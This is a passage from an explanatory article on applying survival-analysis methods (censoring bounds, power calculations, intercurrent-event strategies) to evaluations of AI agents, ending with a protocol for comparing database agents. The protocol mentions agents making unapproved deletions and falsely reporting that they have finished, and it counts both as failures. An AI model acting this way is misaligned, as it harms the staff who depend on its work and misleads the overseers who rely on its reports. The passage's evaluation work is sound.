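Often only some of the early endings are informative, and the log doesn't record which. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for outcomes measured once, rather than for event times. In its example, a treatment appears to raise a risk by 17 percentage points, but about 21% of outcomes are missing. The bounds on the effect run from −7 to 35 points, so the treatment might lower the risk. If the researcher knows that two thirds of the missing outcomes are informative, the bounds narrow to about 0 to 28 points. Adding the assumption that patients with informatively missing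 outcomes have a higher risk than the others narrows them to 4 to 26 points, which settles the direction of the effect.

The same reasoning could apply to an agent whose runs end partly because it gives up and partly because the server fails. Suppose a tester believes that harmless server faults caused half of A's 440 early endings. If 78% of those 220 runs would have reached step 30, as Kaplan–Meier implies, and nothing is assumed about the other 220, A's survival is between about 0.45 and 0.56. This range is half as wide as the original, but it excludes the true value of 0.427 because the tester's assumption was wrong and all 440 runs were in fact struggling.

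*Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) bounds the effect of a characteristic, which for agents might be task length, and allows any relationship between censoring and failure. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) bounds the error of forecasts. If a run stops early, its forecast error is lowest if the run would have failed just as its predicted chance of survival fell to one half. Filling in the most and least favourable failure times gives the lowest and highest possible error. A tester could use this to check a system that warns when a conversation is about to go wrong.

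### Early endings and precision

Adding more runs reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow the bounds. With 2,000 runs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for A has a sampling error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, and 20,000 runs would reduce this to less than one point. The bounds would still be 0.367 and 0.587, 22 points apart, because the same share of runs would end early. Money would be better spent on resuming stopped runs, which would narrow the bounds.

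Early endings also reduce precision even when they are completely harmless. A's log shows 826 failures, but without early endings there would have been 1,146. When researchers compare two groups with Cox regression, the variance of the logarithm of the estimated hazard ratio is approximately

1/D₁ + 1/D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of failures in the two groups. Bratton and colleagues derive the expected numbers for several strategies. With a constant failure rate λ and a constant rate of early endings κ, the share of runs in which the tester sees a failure before an early ending, up to time t, is

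λ/(λ + κ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + κ)t))

Suppose two agents each make 500 runs with a horizon of 30 steps. Their failure rates are 2% and 1.4% per step, and both agents' runs end early at a rate of 4% per step, independently of failure. The table shows the power of the comparison, which is the chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

| Analysis | Expected events | Hazard ratio | Power |
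|---|---|---|---|
| Runs resume unchanged, and the tester keeps counting | 226 and 171 | 0.70 | 94% |
| Runs are censored when they end early | 139 and 104 | 0.70 | 79% |
| Early endings count as failures | 417 and 401 | 0.90 | 33% |

The tester who censors would need about 820 runs per agent, instead of 500, to get back to 94% power. The composite strategy has the most events but by far the lowest power, because most of its events are early endings, and the agents don't differ in how often they end early. If one agent also ended early much less often, the composite strategy could have the highest power, but that wouldn't be a reason to choose it, because it estimates a different quantity.

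Counting outcomes after patients stop treatment doesn't always preserve a trial's statistical power. Bratton and colleagues recalculated the power of a trial of mepolizumab, a drug that reduces the need for nasal surgery. With 200 patients per group, the trial had about 90% power if everyone stayed on treatment. In fact, 17% of the placebo group and 11% of the mepolizumab group stopped early. If patients lost all benefit as soon as they stopped the drug, the power would have been 85%, and the trial would have needed 225 patients per group to restore it to about 90%.

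Bratton and colleagues simulated trials in which early endings were strongly linked to failure. For one composite analysis, the simulation gave 81% power, while their formula, which assumes no such link, gave 56%. Simulating the whole test is the safer way to choose the number of runs for agents that tend to stop when they are in trouble.

### A protocol for one evaluation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its database agent with a new one. Staff answer the agent's questions during the day and have to redo any job it abandons. The tester writes down the following before the first run.

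| Attribute | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Clean-up jobs like those of the past six months, represented by 400 drawn at random |
| Treatment | The new or the current agent, with the company's instructions, its limits of 60 minutes and two million tokens, automatic context resets, and a program that answers questions as staff would |
| Variable | The step of the first unapproved deletion or the step at which the agent stops without finishing the job, whichever comes first |
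| Intercurrent events | The endings and interruptions in the next table |
| Summary | The difference between the agents in the share of runs free of both events after step 30 |

Each agent attempts each job five times, which gives 2,000 runs per agent. The strategies follow from what the company would experience.

| Event | Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes, and a checking program confirms it | While-running | Count the run as free of failure up to step 30 |
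| The agent wrongly reports that it has finished | Composite | Count a failure at that step |
| The agent gives up, refuses or produces three outputs in a row that the software can't execute | Composite | Count a failure at that step |
| The run reaches the time or token limit | Composite | Count a failure at that step |
| The agent asks a question | Treatment policy | Answer it and keep counting |
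| The software resets the context | Treatment policy | Keep counting |
| The tester's own equipment fails | Hypothetical | Resume the run from its saved state |
| The agent causes a fault, or nobody can find the cause | Composite | Count a failure at that step |

The time limit is in minutes and the variable is in steps, but this mismatch can't bias the result here, because the tester counts a timeout as a failure instead of censoring the run.

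The log records why each run ended and what triggered the end. At each step, it records the time, tokens used and cost, so that the tester can later redo the analysis with run length measured in a different unit. It also records error messages, repeated commands and context resets in the order they occurred. When a run stops, the software saves the agent's context, the sandbox and the exact model version.

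If the tester can resume every run that an equipment fault stopped, the main analysis is a simple count. If some can't be resumed, the tester censors them and gives extra weight to runs that continued and were similar in job, pace, earlier errors and earlier resets. Five attempts at the same job tend to turn out alike, so the tester calculates the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole jobs rather than single runs. If about half of the runs succeed, the interval will extend 3 to 7 percentage points either way, depending on how alike the attempts are. Giving both agents the same jobs should make it somewhat narrower. If the company would switch agents for an improvement of 2 percentage points, it needs to test them on more jobs.

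The sensitivity analysis covers the runs that the tester couldn't resume. It multiplies their hazard after the fault by 0, 0.5, 2 and 5, then assumes that they failed immediately, and reports the multiplier at which the two agents' results are equal. A separate analysis treats the unexplained faults as caused by the tester's equipment. ICH advises changing one assumption at a time, since otherwise it's unclear which one changed the result.

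As a supplementary result, the tester reports the cumulative incidence of unapproved deletions alone, because the company may consider an unapproved deletion much worse than an abandoned job. The tester also reports the number and timing of each kind of ending for each agent, and marks every analysis as planned or added later. If something happens that the protocol doesn't cover, such as the provider switching some runs to a substitute model, the tester records the rule chosen to handle it, the date of the decision and how the rule changes the question.
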